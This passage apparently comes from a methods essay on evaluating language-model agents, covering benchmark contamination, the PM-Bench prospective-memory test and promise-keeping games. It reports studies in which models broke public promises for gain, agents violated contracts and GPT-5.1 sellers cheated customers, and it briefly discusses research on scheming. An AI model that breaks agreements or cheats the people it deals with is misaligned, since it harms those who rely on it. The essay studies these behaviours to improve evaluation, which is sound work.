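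The control is different here because no single demand matters most. The evaluator mainly needs to rule out familiarity with the questions, and can do so by adding new or reworded versions of some of them. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically changed scores. If a model leads on the published questions but not on the new ones, leaked answers may explain its lead.

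Before running the benchmarks, the evaluator should set the weight of each one and decide how large a lead must be to count. They should also record cheating separately. The result will apply only to the model versions and harnesses tested, on roughly the same mix of tasks.

A model that clearly wins in one environment can lose in another. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored almost the same on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark (85.7% and 85.9%). But on the easiest version of a scheduling task in *EconEvals*, Gemini scored 63.5 out of 100 and GPT-4o only 37.4. On the easiest pricing task, GPT-4o scored 76.1 and Gemini 68.8. An evaluator who used only one of these tasks could have judged either model stronger, depending on the task.

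Published leaderboards can also mislead when developers choose which scores to report. Kearns cites work by Singh and colleagues, who found that selective reporting by companies had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the published score will be about 15 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding in advance which version of each model to test and running the tests themselves.

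### Will this model keep track of its obligations for a year?

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model will do at least 95% of its agreed tasks at the right time, without acting on any that have been cancelled. This is mostly a question about capability, because the model has to remember each task while doing other work, recognize when it is due, and keep track of changes. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory.

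*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test of prospective memory for agents. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, picks one of three everyday activities, and decides whether any of its postponed tasks is due. For example, it may have to take medicine at 21:00, or book an appointment once a slot opens. Some tasks change or get cancelled during the week, and the menu of actions includes decoys. For 15 of the tasks, the agent can find out that the task is due only by checking the right source, such as its email.

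The main score balances two kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of tasks done when due, FP the number of actions taken when they weren't due, and FN the number of due tasks missed. The score treats both errors alike, but a company may not. With 81 tasks, an agent that does 50 of them and never acts wrongly scores about 76%. So does an agent that does 70 but also takes 32 wrong actions. If the tasks were payments, the first agent would leave 31 bills unpaid and the second would make 32 payments it shouldn't have made. The evaluator should therefore fix separate limits for misses and false alarms before the runs.

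Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups. In the best set-up, where the agent could choose to receive periodic prompts to check its sources, the average F1 was 65.1%. (The abstract attributes this figure to a GPT-5.4 agent, but the results table gives GPT-5.4 79.1% in that set-up. The 65.1% is the average of all eight models.)

A high F1 would be a misleading answer to the company's question, because only seven of the 81 tasks carry over from one day to another. An agent that failed all seven but did everything else perfectly would still have an F1 of 95%, despite never keeping an obligation overnight. In Liu and Gabriel's results, no set-up got more than half of these seven tasks right on average. Even these tasks last only days, so they are weak evidence about what an agent would remember after six months.

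The company would need a much longer simulation, with obligations that come due after a day, a month and half a year. The other work should be easy, because difficult bargaining would also test other skills. In the control version, the harness would show the agent a complete, up-to-date list of its obligations before every decision. If the agent does far better with the list, its main problem is memory.

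PM-Bench has no such control. In one set-up the agent keeps its own to-do list, but it can forget to write something down or write it down wrongly. Keeping the list raised average F1 from 60.0% to 62.8%, mostly by reducing false alarms. Across the eight models, the agents did 21 of 56 overnight tasks with the list and 25 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results also suggest a second control, a version of the simulation that shows the agent every new message automatically. A perfect list of obligations wouldn't help an agent that never opens its email. Agents did worst on tasks that required checking a source other than the clock, succeeding at most 17% of the time in any set-up. In the basic set-up, they checked a source only about 13 times in 80 steps. But more checking isn't enough by itself. A set-up with several cooperating agents checked more than 200 times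 per run, yet it completed only 5% of the tasks that required checking and had a lower F1 than the basic set-up.

The simulation would also need many long obligations. With only 20 that last six months, a success rate of 90% would have a standard error of almost 7 percentage points, too large to tell whether the agent meets the company's 95% standard. The result would also apply only to agents with the same memory tools. Liu and Gabriel warn against treating a high score on PM-Bench as proof that an agent is ready for high-stakes work.

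### Will it keep agreements when breaking them pays?

Whether a model keeps its agreements is a question about propensity, because a model that understands an agreement may still break it. The real setting has to include a gain from breaking the agreement, someone who relies on it, and some chance of being found out. The answer could depend on any of these, so an evaluator needs more than one environment.

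Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* that nine models broke public promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average. That figure combines very different acts, so a company would be wrong to conclude from it that models can't be trusted with contracts.

In one of the six games, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns $3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 times their own effort. Suppose a model has promised 5 and everyone else has promised 2. The model loses $4 if it keeps its promise, but if it lowers its effort to 2, it earns $2 and nobody else loses anything. In another game, four players can each put up to 5 tokens into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. A model that breaks a promise to put in all 5 and puts in none gains about 3.1 tokens, while each of the others loses about 1.9. In the study, models broke their promises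 in 72.9% of the opportunities where this helped them without hurting the group, but in only 38.4% of those where it helped them at the group's expense.

A bigger problem is that the instructions tell the model its goal is to maximise its payout, so a model that keeps a promise at the expense of its payout is disobeying them. The researchers also assigned the promises, so that every model would face the same opportunities. They expect that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too, but that may be wrong if models, like many people, treat a commitment they made themselves as more binding. The games are also played only once, so a player who breaks a promise never has to deal with the others again.

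The researchers also conclude that models mostly showed no awareness when they broke promises. But the prompt asked only for an action and brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the broken promise and not mentioned it.

A better test would use several settings that differ in a few controlled ways. For example, breaking the agreement could bring no gain, a small gain or a large one. The other party could be able or unable to see what the model did, and the two could deal with each other once or repeatedly, which makes 12 versions in total. The evaluator should use at least two unrelated stories, such as a supply contract and a shared workspace, because the story can change a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. The instructions should match the ones the company will use, and a second set could explicitly tell the model to honour its agreements.

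The versions without any gain are the control. If a model breaks 20% of agreements when it gains nothing, it may be forgetting or misunderstanding them. In the promise games, models similarly took 19.3% of the opportunities to break a promise in a way that helped neither themselves nor the group, although some of these may have been failed gambles. A model that breaks agreements only when nobody can see it do so is more worrying. An average over all 12 versions could hide this, so the evaluator should report each version separately and record who was harmed. To check that the model understood the choice, they could also ask it, in separate runs, what it agreed to and which action would give it the largest gain.

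Existing studies give particular reason to vary whether agents deal with each other repeatedly. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents violated contracts when it was convenient. Telling them not to, or giving them incentives based on future dealings, reduced violations, but the agents often achieved substantially less. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), however, sellers running on GPT-5.1 cheated customers widely even when they dealt with them repeatedly. The customers, which were also language models, seemed to respond mostly to prices, so the sellers lost little by cheating. Repeated dealing may restrain a model only if the other party reacts to being cheated.

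The evaluator should also state whether the agent has a lasting identity. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to protect. Results from agents that keep the same name for a year may not apply to agents that exist for one transaction.

### Do designers find what they expect?

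Purpose-built tests give their designers a lot of freedom, so someone who expects models to break agreements can keep raising the reward for breaking them until they do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a related objection to research on scheming, which is when an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. It argues that these studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, and compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, where researchers badly wanted a particular result. It accepts that some studies of scheming are well designed and that future systems might scheme.

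The objection is strongest when a designer tunes an environment and then reports results from that same environment, which is a form of circular analysis. The objection also applies to ordinary benchmarks, since their designers choose the questions. But a single scenario is much easier to adjust to fit one hypothesis than a suite of hundreds of tasks.

One remedy is to register the hypothesis and the analysis publicly before collecting data. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends fixing the prompts, the model settings, the analysis and the limits of the claim. The paper describes this as essential because data from language models are so easy to generate that researchers can try many versions and report the best. If there are no real effects, a researcher who makes 15 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level has a 54% chance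 of at least one false positive.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) shows both the value of registration and its main weakness. The study's registration listed four hypotheses and divided the 5% significance threshold by 15 to allow for the number of tests. It also disclosed that the researchers had already seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks. Readers have to trust such disclosures, because anyone can run a cheap experiment privately and register it afterwards, and this study cost less than $5 in computing.

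*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a way to prevent researchers from tuning their prompts on the model they test. They register the prompts, the scoring and a rule for choosing the model before that model exists, then run the decisive test once it is released. The rule might accept the next model from certain developers that costs less than a given amount and reaches a minimum benchmark score. This method would suit a general claim about how models treat agreements, but it is less useful to a company that has to decide this month whether to use an existing model.

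That company can instead use held-out environments, tuning the test on some settings and drawing its conclusions from others. Programs that generate environments make this easy. The one behind PM-Bench, for example, can produce a new week from a new starting number. Testing on new weeks shows whether a result depends on the details of one schedule. But every week shares the designers' idea of what an obligation is, so the company can use an environment built by somebody else to check whether the result depends on the designers' assumptions.

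Reuse also helps, because people with different expectations may notice faults that the designers missed. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has already tested more agents on PM-Bench. The instructions in its appendix tell the agent that it is taking a prospective memory test and will get no reminders. An employer would rarely give a new assistant such a warning, and an agent that has read it may take more care than usual. Everyone who reuses the test with those instructions repeats the problem. A second team could avoid this by building its own environment from the same written claim, without seeing the first one.
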